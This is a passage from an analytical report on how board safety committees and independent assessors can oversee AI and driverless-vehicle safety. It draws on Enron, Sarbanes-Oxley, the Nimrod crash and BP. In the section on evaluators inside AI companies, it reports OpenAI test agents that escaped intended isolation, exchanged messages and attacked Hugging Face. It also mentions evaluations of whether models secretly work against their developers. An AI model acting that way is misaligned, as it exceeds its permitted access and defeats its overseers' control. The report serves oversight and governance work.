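| Fastow promised LJM2's investors far higher returns than the 18 percent he had told directors to expect | They could have asked for LJM2's annual report |
| An Enron employee managed and partly owned Chewco, another supposedly outside partnership | Managers did not tell them |
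| Enron had bought back assets it had just sold to the partnerships | The lists that the audit committee reviewed left this out |
| Two Raptors could not pay what they owed | Managers received a daily report on this and did not pass it on |

Powers and colleagues fall between the two sides. They think the board could reasonably rely on Andersen's judgment of the accounts, and they do not blame the directors for failing to act on information that others withheld. But they fault the board for approving Fastow's role and asking so little afterwards. They argue that a board should probably refuse a deal that needs as many controls as this one did.

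Enron's directors did not need hindsight to see that a finance chief should not negotiate against his own company. An Andersen partner had called the idea terrible in an email a month before the board approved it. The list of warnings as a whole does benefit from hindsight, because investigators picked them out of hundreds of boxes of documents after Enron had collapsed.

Enron is limited evidence that directors cannot oversee what they cannot verify, because some of the important questions did not require accounting expertise. Expert accountants might have argued for days about whether a Raptor met the 3 percent rule, but a lay director could have asked who would pay if Enron's stock price fell, how much Fastow was making, and whether anyone had checked that the deals were fair. Enron's directors were mostly better qualified than a lay director and still did not get answers to these questions.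 They failed more at oversight than at verification, although Chewco and the hidden deals show that some facts would probably have escaped a more diligent board too.

### Gatekeepers, independence and group psychology

Legal scholars disagreed about why such a board had done so little. John Coffee of Columbia Law School argued in *Understanding Enron* (2002) that the main problem lay with gatekeepers, the outside professionals whose approval investors rely on, including auditors, securities analysts, credit-rating agencies and lawyers. Directors also depend on these gatekeepers, so a board can do little if they all fail.

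In theory, a large auditor should not risk its reputation for one client, and Enron's fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Coffee suggested two reasons why this incentive had weakened in the 1990s. Court decisions and new laws had made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Auditors had also begun to sell much more consulting, so a client could quietly punish its auditor by canceling a consulting contract. Firing the auditor would require disclosure and might alarm investors.

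Coffee could point beyond Enron to a rise in corrections of published earnings, from an average of about 49 a year between 1990 and 1997 to 156 in 2000. Sixteen of the 17 analysts who covered Enron were still recommending its shares in October 2001. Coffee thought Enron's board was too unusual to explain the wider rise in corrections, since hardly any other company had let its finance chief run such partnerships. But he acknowledged that investors in a booming market may have stopped caring what gatekeepers thought. His account explains why nobody warned the board clearly, but not why directors who had received some warning did not follow it up.

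Jeffrey Gordon, also of Columbia, paid more attention to the directors. In *What Enron Means for the Management and Control of the Modern Business Corporation* (2002), he described a board that was splendid on paper but had lost much of its independence through consulting fees, donations and long service. He later added that because the board had given executives so much stock-based pay, it needed to watch the accounts unusually closely.

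The bonuses for 2000 support his point. Enron paid its executives about $750 million in cash for a year in which it reported net income of $975 million, and the directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had not known the total. Apparently nobody on the pay committee had added up the bonus plans. The committee already had the information it needed, so an independent source would not have helped much.

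Financial ties may not explain the board's behavior, because directors without consulting contracts or donations to protect voted the same way as directors who had them. Jaedicke, whose committee had the best chance of stopping the deals, had no such ties.

Donald Langevoort of Georgetown offered a psychological explanation that fits these directors better. In *The Human Nature of Corporate Boards*, published in 2001 before Enron collapsed, he argued that boards value harmony and tend to stick to past decisions. Directors who have chosen a chief executive and praised his strategy find it hard to accept evidence that they were wrong. In later work he suggested that companies promote unusually confident people, who may sincerely believe their own overoptimistic reports to the board.

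Enron's directors described their relations as harmonious and said they greatly respected management. In May 2000, the finance committee heard that LJM2 had produced over $2 billion in cash flow for Enron in six months, and that Fastow was spending three hours a week on the partnerships. Nobody asked how he achieved this in so little time. At a meeting in October 2001, directors learned of a charge of about $800 million and an anonymous employee's letter about related deals. Most told investigators they left believing the company was on track.

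Langevoort's explanation is hard to test, because many successful boards are also harmonious and nobody interviews their directors to find out which warnings they ignored. It still gives a safety committee another reason to set conditions early for refusing a launch, before its members have praised the product in public. But Langevoort also thought that a suspicious board could lose management's trust and hear less, the same danger as in the model of friendly boards.

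The explanations are compatible. Even a complacent committee might have acted if Andersen had spoken plainly, and a more demanding committee might have forced Andersen to do so. Because the auditor and the committee failed together, we cannot tell from Enron which check matters more.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after the telecom company WorldCom admitted to an accounting fraud of its own. The Act drew on several of the diagnoses at once:

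- **Audit committees.** Every member must be independent and may take no consulting fee from the company, however small. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and runs a channel for anonymous complaints about the accounts. It can also hire its own advisers at the company's expense.
- **Financial experts.** A company must disclose whether its audit committee has a financial expert and, if not, explain why.
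- **Consulting.** An auditor may not also do a client's bookkeeping, design its financial systems, run its internal audit or sell it several other services. The audit committee must approve most of the services that remain legal, such as tax advice.
- **Internal controls.** Management must assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must test them too.
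- **A regulator of auditors.** The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register audit firms, set auditing standards, inspect the firms' work and punish them. Its budget comes mainly from fees on listed companies, so it does not depend on winning business from the firms it inspects.

Under these rules, Wakeham could not have kept both his consulting contract and his seat on the audit committee, and Andersen could not have run Enron's internal audit. The committee would have had a clear right to hire another accounting firm to examine the Raptors. This answers part of the argument against board committees, which assumes that management chooses and pays the experts. Congress took that power from management for financial audits, and a company could do the same for safety by giving the power to a committee in its charter.

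The Act could not make a committee use its powers. Enron's charter already required the audit committee to assess the quality of the company's accounting and ensure that its auditor was independent. The Act also did not ban waivers like the one Fastow received, although companies must now disclose them promptly. Public disclosure might have been enough in this case, because Enron's earlier filings described the partnerships so obscurely that few investors understood them.

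### Romano's criticism and the later evidence

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School attacked the Act in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She reviewed the research behind four of its rules: fully independent audit committees, the limits on consulting, a ban on company loans to executives, and a requirement that executives personally certify the accounts.

Romano found little support for any of these rules. Most studies of audit committees did not show that making every member independent improved a company's accounts or performance, though some found that having a financial expert helped. Yet Congress required independence and made companies disclose only whether they had an expert. Most of about two dozen studies found no link between an auditor's consulting fees and the quality of its audits. Romano blamed a rushed Congress for adopting proposals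 that were already in circulation, and she would have let companies opt out of these rules.

Her critics replied that she had asked too much of the evidence. Robert Prentice and David Spence argued in 2007 that she had underrated the studies that supported the Act and that newer research favored it. Data on consulting fees were also thin because companies had begun to disclose them only in 2001. Coffee later argued that a legislature that waits for calm and conclusive evidence will probably never act, because companies that oppose reform are well organized, while investors are scattered and pay attention only after a disaster.

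Both sides have a point about safety committees. No study has shown that an independent safety committee makes AI models or driverless cars safer, so an AI company that adopts one is relying on analogy, as Congress did. But a company can try a committee, measure which problems it catches, and change it much more easily than Congress can amend a federal law.

Later research on the Act is fairly encouraging, although it does not establish exactly which rule was responsible. Restatements rose to more than 1,500 in 2006, then fell by more than half over the next few years. The early rise was probably partly a sign of success, because the new tests of internal controls uncovered old mistakes. A safety committee might likewise see more reported incidents in its first years, and it would be wrong to treat that as a failure.

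In a 2010 paper, Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the size at which the internal control rules applied. He reported that the rules led companies to state their earnings more cautiously but also cost small companies a noticeable part of their market value. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had stopped auditing listed companies after the Act, and that these tended to be the weaker ones.

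The best evidence that the regulator improved auditing comes from foreign audit firms. Some countries allowed American inspections and others refused, although companies from both groups were listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and issued more warnings that a client might fail. Their clients also appeared to manipulate earnings less. The prospect of inspection seems to make auditors more willing to report bad news, which Andersen failed to do at Enron.

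Even after two decades of inspections, and with detailed professional standards in place, inspectors found significant gaps in the evidence behind about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023. They deliberately choose risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for safety assessments, because nobody inspects them in this way.

### How far a safety assessment resembles an audit

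Financial audits work partly because auditors compare accounts with agreed standards, need a license, and can be sued, and because companies have to correct material errors in public. In 2026, AI and vehicle safety have only parts of this system.

Accountants have agreed on detailed rules for measuring revenue and debt, so when Enron and Andersen reviewed Chewco again in 2001, they could conclude that it had never met the 3 percent rule. Autonomous vehicle companies have UL 4600, but it is voluntary and lets each company define "safe". An assessor can therefore judge whether a safety case follows the standard without judging whether the taxis are safe enough.

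AI developers have less than that. Winecoff warned in 2024 that without professional standards for AI audits, companies could engage in "audit washing" by hiring an auditor that will not look very hard. The outside evaluators who have since gained access to AI companies still lack such standards.

Detailed standards have a drawback too. Enron's staff designed deals to satisfy the letter of the accounting rules but not their purpose, and a company could do the same with a safety standard. If a standard required 10,000 simulated encounters with buses, the invented taxi company could use only rigid buses and no articulated ones.

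Licensing is equally uneven. An American accountant who signs an audit needs a state license and can lose it. Neither vehicle companies nor AI developers have to use a licensed safety assessor. California's October 2026 laws on validating AI auditors are a start, but validation falls short of creating a profession with exams, a disciplinary record and members who fear expulsion.

Auditors also face serious legal risk. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the auditor if the accounts it approved were materially wrong, and the auditor then has to show that it investigated with reasonable care. Andersen also faced criminal prosecution. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

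A robotaxi company can expect lawsuits when its cars hurt people, but its assessor's liability is much less certain. A pedestrian who sued the assessor for negligence would have to persuade a court that an assessor hired by the company owed her a duty of care. AI evaluators are in a similar position. If their contracts commit them only to helping the company, they may risk little more than their reputation by writing a careless report.

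The greatest difference may be how errors come to light. When Enron corrected its accounts for Chewco and LJM1, it cut its reported net income for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, about 19 percent. Investors learned that the old figures were wrong, by how much, and who had approved them. Restatements have also given researchers hundreds of failures to study, which let them test whether having accounting experts on audit committees helps.

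Crash reports and recalls play a similar role in vehicle safety. Cruise, for example, recalled 950 driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian in 2023. The public learns from a recall that an earlier judgment of safety was wrong, and often learns what the fault was.

AI developers have disclosed some incidents, and California requires the largest developers to report the most serious incidents to the state. But American law does not appear to require a developer to publish a corrected safety case when it discovers that an old one was wrong. A bad safety case can also go unnoticed for a long time. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 50, rather than the one in 1,000 stated in the safety case, the company still has about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. False profits tend to be discovered sooner because the company eventually runs short of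 cash.

An auditor can also check some figures with outsiders, for example by asking a bank how much cash a client holds. No outsider has a comparable record of how a new model will behave. A safety case is a prediction, while a financial audit mostly concerns the past. Safety assessors therefore have to rely more on judgment, which makes their independence more important and makes it harder to prove afterwards that they were dishonest or careless.

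### Four layers without a regulator

The White House accord borrows its structure from this system. As the National Law Review points out, companies in many regulated industries already have similar layers of controls. But Enron had most of these controls before it collapsed. It had approval forms for Fastow's deals, two senior officers who were supposed to check them, one of the world's largest audit firms, and an audit committee led by an accounting professor.

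After Enron, Congress mainly changed how these layers relate to each other. It set rules for who hires the auditor, what else the auditor may sell, whom the auditor answers to and who inspects the auditor's work. The accord covers almost none of this. It sets no qualifications or independence rules for the external auditor and has no equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

The six companies could adopt several of the missing rules themselves. Each board committee could choose and pay the assessor, bar it from selling other services to the company, and call its staff between meetings. No member of Enron's audit committee told investigators of ever having done this last thing with Andersen. A company would find it much harder to do the regulator's job, because its committee cannot demand the assessor's files on five other AI companies to check whether the assessor ever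 gives any of them bad news.

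## Reliance on outside safety consultants

Directors who cannot check a safety case can hire consultants to do it. The fourth step of the argument against board committees is that this doesn't help, because management chooses, pays and informs the consultants. This fairly describes most outside assessments of AI models and driverless vehicles so far, but a company could arrange them differently. An assessment's value also depends on what the assessor examined, which companies often describe vaguely.

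### What an assessor can examine

A company might announce an independent audit of its safety after an assessor has examined any one of four things:

- **The process.** Does the company have sensible rules for writing and updating its safety case, and do its staff follow them? An assessor at the invented taxi company might confirm that engineers review the simulator every year without asking what is in it.
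- **The safety case.** Does the written argument hold together? A careful reader might notice that it never mentions which kinds of bus the simulator contains.
- **The evidence.** Are the results accurate and relevant? An assessor who opened the simulator's list of vehicles would find rigid buses and no articulated ones.
- **The system.** How does the taxi behave in tests that the assessor designs? She could hire an articulated bus, park it across the taxi's path on a closed course, and watch.

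A process audit is usually the cheapest option, since it consists mostly of interviews and reading. It suits a safety case that changes with every software update, because good habits carry over to the next version, while a test result may not. But it gives very little evidence about whether the taxi is safe today. Testing the system answers that question most directly, but only for the situations the assessor thinks of, so a week on the closed course won't show her how the taxi handles buses if she never thinks to include them.

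The Center for Auto Safety's *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) includes a yes-or-no question on whether a company's vehicle has passed a safety case audit by competent, qualified and independent auditors. A company could tick "yes" in good faith after a process audit. Directors should ask which of the four things the auditors examined.

### Waymo, Gatik and Einride

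TÜV SÜD's 2025 audits of Waymo examined the company's "methods and processes", as its chief safety officer put it. ISO 15026-2, one of the standards Waymo says its safety case program satisfied, lists the parts such a case must have but doesn't specify how good they need to be. The announcement of the audits mentions no weaknesses. TÜV SÜD may not have found any, but Waymo's directors should read the auditor's own report to be sure.

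In late 2024, the driverless-trucking company Gatik announced that TÜV SÜD would assess its whole operation, from cybersecurity to safety culture, under more than 700 headings. The assessment "must be completed and closed" before Gatik ran driverless trucks at scale. Another firm, Edge Case Research, would help with engineering and testing, so TÜV SÜD would not have to judge its own advice.

On April 14, 2025, Gatik (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had independently validated the evaluation of its safety case and its functional safety, which concerns what happens when a component fails. In a later correction, Gatik (2025) wrote that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its approach to both, and called the review a "preliminary assessment" and a "progress checkpoint". Gatik also removed a claim that TÜV SÜD had found "substantial rigor". A director who read only the first announcement would have thought that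 an outsider had approved the safety case itself.

Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025), published six days after the first announcement, lists six areas that TÜV SÜD's full assessment would cover. The company began driverless deliveries a few months later, and by January 2026 Gatik (2026) described them as at scale. Gatik has since written that it completed an independent review of "key components" of its safety framework before the launch, which sounds like less than the full assessment it had promised. TÜV SÜD may have done more than Gatik has announced, but Gatik's directors should know which of the 700 headings no outsider has reviewed.

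Einride, a Swedish company, builds and runs electric trucks without a cab. Its *Independently assessing the Safety Case for our Autonomous Trucks* describes an audit by the research institute RISE that went further than Waymo's. RISE examined the company's organization as well as the safety case for its latest truck and software. It reached a conclusion about the truck itself, reporting "satisfactory safety" for the truck's design and intended operating conditions. However, Einride describes this as an assessment of evidence that Einride supplied, and mentions no tests by RISE.

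RISE's findings also went to the Swedish transport regulator, whose rules for trials had set the scope of the audit. An assessor has an extra reason to be careful if a regulator will rely on its report. In May 2026, Einride (2026) announced a further assessment, also a process audit, in which TÜV SÜD would use documented evidence to judge how the company manages changes to its trucks and its safety case.

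All three companies hired their own assessors and wrote the public accounts of the results, all of which were favorable. A company that did badly would probably not publicize it, so the published results likely overstate how often companies do well.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

At AI companies, outsiders have focused more on evidence and on the systems themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published reviews of the incident in August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, findings that a process audit could not have produced.

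But METR called its investigation brief, and it covered a single incident. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at OpenAI. The company's safety committee would want someone independent to examine the other 79, if only to find out whether they were as serious as the state claims.

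A review after an incident comes too late to prevent it, and a test just before release may also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, adds that many risks depend on the controls around a model, such as whether the company monitors every place where it uses the model. It therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. This makes sense, although Apollo hoped to do such work itself.

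Anthropic has come closest to giving that access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors a month later.

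| Company | Assessor | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether selected models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Apollo plans to publish its methods, conclusions and limitations |
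| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Reports planned |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Reports planned |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Findings planned |

Most of this work would be valuable to a board committee. Goodfire's is closer to ordinary consulting, since its main audience is the researchers whose models it studies. None of the work, as described, covers the whole argument for releasing a particular model, so a committee would still have to ask someone to combine the findings.

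NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI fell far short of Sam Altman's promise to give outsiders employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation.

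The approved list seriously restricts an assessor who is supposed to find what management missed. At the taxi company, the one engineer who knows about the missing buses might not be on the list. She might also decide not to write to the assessor if she knew her employer would find out.

thezvi thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well and may have kept its promise under the White House accord, while failing to meet Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. If so, it is because the accord asks for so little. It has no rules on assessors' qualifications or independence, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore both comply with assessments of very different quality. Desai's own firm sells accredited assessments, so it might benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap.

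State laws may fill some of this gap. Illinois will require safety audits from 2028. California's process for validating AI auditors should help committees avoid incompetent ones, but it will not show whether a competent auditor has examined the right evidence.

### The Nimrod safety case

An independent adviser can add nothing even when nobody has threatened or bribed it. On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably come into contact with a hot pipe. The Nimrod's recently completed safety case should have identified this danger.

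The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review*, which he published in 2009, describes how three organizations produced the safety case. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, wrote it for a team in the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. It presented the work as complete at a meeting in 2004 without telling the customer how much remained. The employee QinetiQ sent to that meeting was poorly briefed and asked no searching questions. Nobody at QinetiQ had read BAE's reports, but the company later supported signing off the work. The ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior official, and the team signed off the safety case without reading the reports carefully.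 It had also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser, which helps to explain why QinetiQ was unclear about its job.

Each organization's involvement gave the others a reason not to check. The ministry could point to an independent adviser, the adviser could assume that BAE knew its own aircraft, and everyone knew that Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

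A lay committee might reasonably have found the safety case reassuring, because a manufacturer, a customer and an adviser all supported it. But the committee could have discovered the problem without knowing anything about fuel systems, by asking QinetiQ which reports it had read and asking BAE how many hazards were still open.

### Pressure on assessors

Carelessness was enough to compromise QinetiQ's assessment, but even a careful assessor might give in to pressure. In Koopman's example, the assessor could lose his job, and the head of engineering threatens to damage his reputation so badly that he never works in the industry again. The assessor also has health problems or a family to support. Koopman deliberately listed many pressures, but he thinks a few of them would probably be enough to corrupt an assessment.

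An outside firm faces milder versions of the same pressure. The taxi company can't fire the firm's staff, but its management can give the next contract to someone else. Other companies might also avoid a firm known for rejecting safety cases.

Technical standards vary in how much independence they require of reviewers. At its strictest level, ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, requires the reviewer to come from a different department. That does little good if both departments answer to a chief executive who needs to launch on time. Under UL 4600, which is stricter, reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest and the basis for their claimed competence, and they can't have helped develop the system. For life-critical systems, an outside organization must also accredit their independence.

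Koopman also asks what happens after an unfavorable assessment. The company might treat it as a veto, as a list of repairs to finish before launch, or as advice it can ignore. Some managers may prefer to hear the result in conversation, so that there is no written record if something goes wrong. He suggests requiring a favorable assessment before any release, so that managers who want to meet their deadline have to work on passing it. This is a good rule if managers can't choose the assessor, but otherwise they might find it easier to hire a lenient one than to fix the vehicle.

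The field is also so small that awkward connections are common. In May 2026, Aurora listed its chief executive, Chris Urmson, as a director of Edge Case Research. Edge Case has worked for at least two other driverless-truck developers. It helped Gatik with engineering, and Torc has hired it to assess Torc's safety case framework and criteria for deciding when there is enough evidence.

Nothing suggests that Urmson has interfered with this work. But Torc's directors should ask whether he can see any of the results, and whether Edge Case would hesitate to recommend a standard that Aurora could not meet. Koopman, a leading critic of assessors' conflicts of interest, himself co-founded Edge Case, which sells assessments.

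Outside evaluators of AI models can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture, one of the evaluators Anthropic has chosen, also earns money by helping businesses use Anthropic's models. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in a model, other parts of the firm might lose business. Accenture can reduce this risk by separating its evaluators from its sales staff, but Anthropic's board committee should know how the firm plans to do that.

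### Random assignment in Gujarat

An experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them much more honest. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits in Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there had to be audited regularly, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor.

The experiment covered 473 industrial plants and lasted two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of the plants in a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four features:

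- Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- The auditor's fee was fixed and came from a central pool, and it was high enough to pay for a proper audit.
- Technical staff later visited some plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were making up numbers to satisfy the regulator.

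Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution moderately, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the reduction came from the plants that polluted most.

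The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed to the improvement. Gujarat also had a regulator who could punish plants that broke the rules, so a truthful report could lead to a penalty. A chimney's emissions are also much easier to remeasure than an AI model's safety. An assessor who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may have made an honest mistake that a second assessment would not reveal.

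Repeat checks are more practical for individual pieces of evidence. A second firm could check the list of vehicles in the taxi company's simulator or rerun a sample of a model's tests. Suppose a false report would earn an assessor an extra $200,000, but exposure would cost it $2 million. Lying would pay only if the chance of exposure were below 10 percent. If the committee had a second firm recheck one report in five, and that firm caught half of the false ones it checked, the chance would be exactly 10 percent. The committee would need to recheck slightly more than one report in five to deter an assessor who cares only about money.

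### What a committee needs to control

An American board cannot copy the Gujarat system by itself, because the United States has no central pool for safety assessments and no regulator to assign the assessors. But its safety committee can take most of the relevant decisions away from management.

The committee should start by choosing the assessor, agreeing the fee and paying it from a budget that the chief executive cannot cut. The money still comes from the company, but the assessor's next contract no longer depends on the people whose work it is judging. Management should also be unable to dismiss the assessor or let the contract lapse. Under the accord's timetable, a company may have to hire its auditor before the committee first meets. In that case, it could offer an initial six-month contract, so that the committee can then make its own choice without firing anyone.

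The committee also has to set the scope of the assessment, because even an honest answer to a badly chosen question can be useless. An assessor asked to "assess our safety case program" would produce something like Waymo's audit, while one asked to "find out which vehicles on our routes are missing from the simulator" would produce a list that includes articulated buses. Directors may not know enough to ask a question that specific, so they could ask the assessor to spend the first week finding the weakest claim in the safety case, then agree the rest of the scope with her. Managers should comment on the scope, since they often know where the problems are, but they should not have the final word. The assessor should also be free to pursue anything worrying she finds outside the scope.

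Only the company's staff can hand over passwords and records, so the committee will depend on management for access. The committee can have the board order the officers to cooperate, and it can ask the assessor to list anything she requested but did not receive. METR has promised to describe the limits on its access at Anthropic and, according to NDTV, wants developers to allow private interviews with their staff. A committee should insist on these interviews.

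Finally, the assessor should send her draft report to the committee and management on the same day. Managers who think she has made a factual mistake can reply in writing, and the directors can read both the draft and the reply. The report should list the documents she read and the tests she ran. Such a list would have exposed QinetiQ immediately. The directors should also meet her without managers present. Arthur Andersen's private meetings with Enron's audit committee show that such meetings aren't enough by themselves, but they give an assessor a chance to express doubts.

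These powers would make most of the argument's fourth step false. Management would no longer choose or pay the assessor, and an assessor with an employee's access could look for herself instead of waiting for a briefing. She would still see only what the company had recorded, which would leave out any danger that nobody had noticed. She might notice such a danger herself, which is the main reason to hire someone who has worked elsewhere.

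The directors also have to judge whether the assessor is any good. They could ask her for past reports in which she refused to approve something, then call those clients and ask what happened next. An assessor who has never refused approval may have had only good clients, but she should be able to explain her record. Section 141(e) of Delaware's code can protect directors in lawsuits even if they make none of these checks and management picks the expert, so a committee that wants a reliable assessment will often have to do more than its lawyers recommend.

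### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of assessors

Companies worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. But a valuable trade secret, such as how a company trained its model, can be important for judging the risk.

This argument is mainly about publication, so a committee does not have to wait for it to be settled. Directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets, and in Delaware they have a right to inspect its records for purposes related to their job. The assessor could write a complete report for the committee and a redacted one for the public. The committee could then compare the two and object if management had removed something merely because it was embarrassing.

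Detailed results about biological weapons are dangerous, so very few people should read them, and the committee may only need to know the assessor's conclusion and how sure she is of it. An assessor who also works for competitors might unintentionally pass valuable ideas between them, so the company could ask for separate teams and a waiting period before anyone switches clients. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its protocols for assessors.

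Company lawyers may also suggest hiring the assessor through a law firm, so that legal privilege keeps the report out of court. This could encourage the assessor to write more frankly. But if management's lawyers instruct the assessor, they could narrow the scope or delay the report, and the committee would lose the control it was trying to gain. A committee that wants privilege should use its own lawyer.

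The time and money an assessment takes depend mostly on how deep it goes. Apollo's six people at OpenAI will do about two person-years of work in four months. If each costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the total would be about $1 million, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. At the taxi company, an engineer might need two days to check each of the 200 pieces of evidence, or well over a year in total. She could check the 20 most important in eight weeks.

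Waiting may cost a company much more than the fee. A company that releases eight models a year can't pause for four months before each one. Evaluators who work inside the company can avoid some of this delay by starting during training, as Apollo recommends. They can then spend the last few weeks on whatever has changed.

Even a well-paid team may be too small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and contrasts it with the large teams of examiners who work inside big banks. He is probably right that six people cannot examine everything, but a committee can still learn a lot from them by asking a few narrow questions, as long as nobody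 describes the answers as an audit of the whole company.

Qualified assessors are hard to find. TÜV SÜD has worked for Waymo, Gatik and Einride, and METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which knows more than most companies about the risks of badly controlled AI agents. Desai suggests that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system. A committee could therefore hire one of each instead of looking for a firm that does everything.

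The shortage gives good assessors some power. A nonprofit with more requests than it can handle can lose a client and still have enough work, and a company that dropped METR after a critical report would have to explain why. But if the same few organizations assess every company, they may all overlook the same problem, in which case hiring a second one would not help the board find it.

If no competent and independent assessor is available to check an important claim, the committee can limit what the company does based on that claim. It could let robotaxis run only on streets for which someone has checked the simulations, or initially limit a model to a small group of customers under close monitoring. Managers who want a wider launch would then have a good reason to help the committee find an assessor.

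## Board safety committees in oil, power and health care

Most AI companies' safety committees are too new to have a record. Directors at oil companies, electric utilities and hospitals have overseen safety for many years, some with outside experts reporting to them. BP's committee is the most useful to study because BP adopted much of what critics of weak committees recommend after one disaster, then had another disaster three years after making those changes.

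### What BP's committee heard before Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

BP's board already had a committee that monitored safety, but none of BP's directors had a background in refining or in preventing explosions, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. The agency concluded that the directors had not overseen safety effectively. BP's executives had told the refinery to cut its 2005 spending by another 25 percent, even though three major accidents had happened there in 2004.

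At the agency's urging, BP paid for an independent review by a panel that was led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, and included Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety arguments. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were also less likely to explode. A robotaxi company would make the same mistake if it treated a drop in minor scrapes as proof that its cars were less likely to kill someone.

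The panel read the safety reports that managers had given the board committee each year. They contained plenty of warnings:

- **2000:** There had been three serious incidents at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland. Managers listed process safety as one of three key risks.
- **2001:** The possible failure of process equipment "remains a high risk issue".
- **2002:** None of BP's divisions had completed every action that followed from its own accident investigations. Managers promised to monitor leaks and overdue inspections.
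- **2003:** The report gave no figures for leaks or overdue inspections. It pointed instead to a fall in major equipment-related incidents from 63 to 37, which the panel considered a poor measure of the risk.
- **2004:** There had been "no material improvement" in the widespread tolerance of people breaking basic safety rules.

Each report also described what managers were doing about the problems. Meanwhile, leaks were increasing at BP's refinery in Toledo, as were overdue inspections at the one in Whiting, Indiana. The committee's reports did not show this. Managers combined the refineries' figures as they passed them up, so even the head of BP's refining business did not formally receive separate numbers for each site.

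A director did not need to know chemical engineering to notice that managers had promised two numbers in 2002 and left them out in 2003. She could have asked for both numbers for each refinery.

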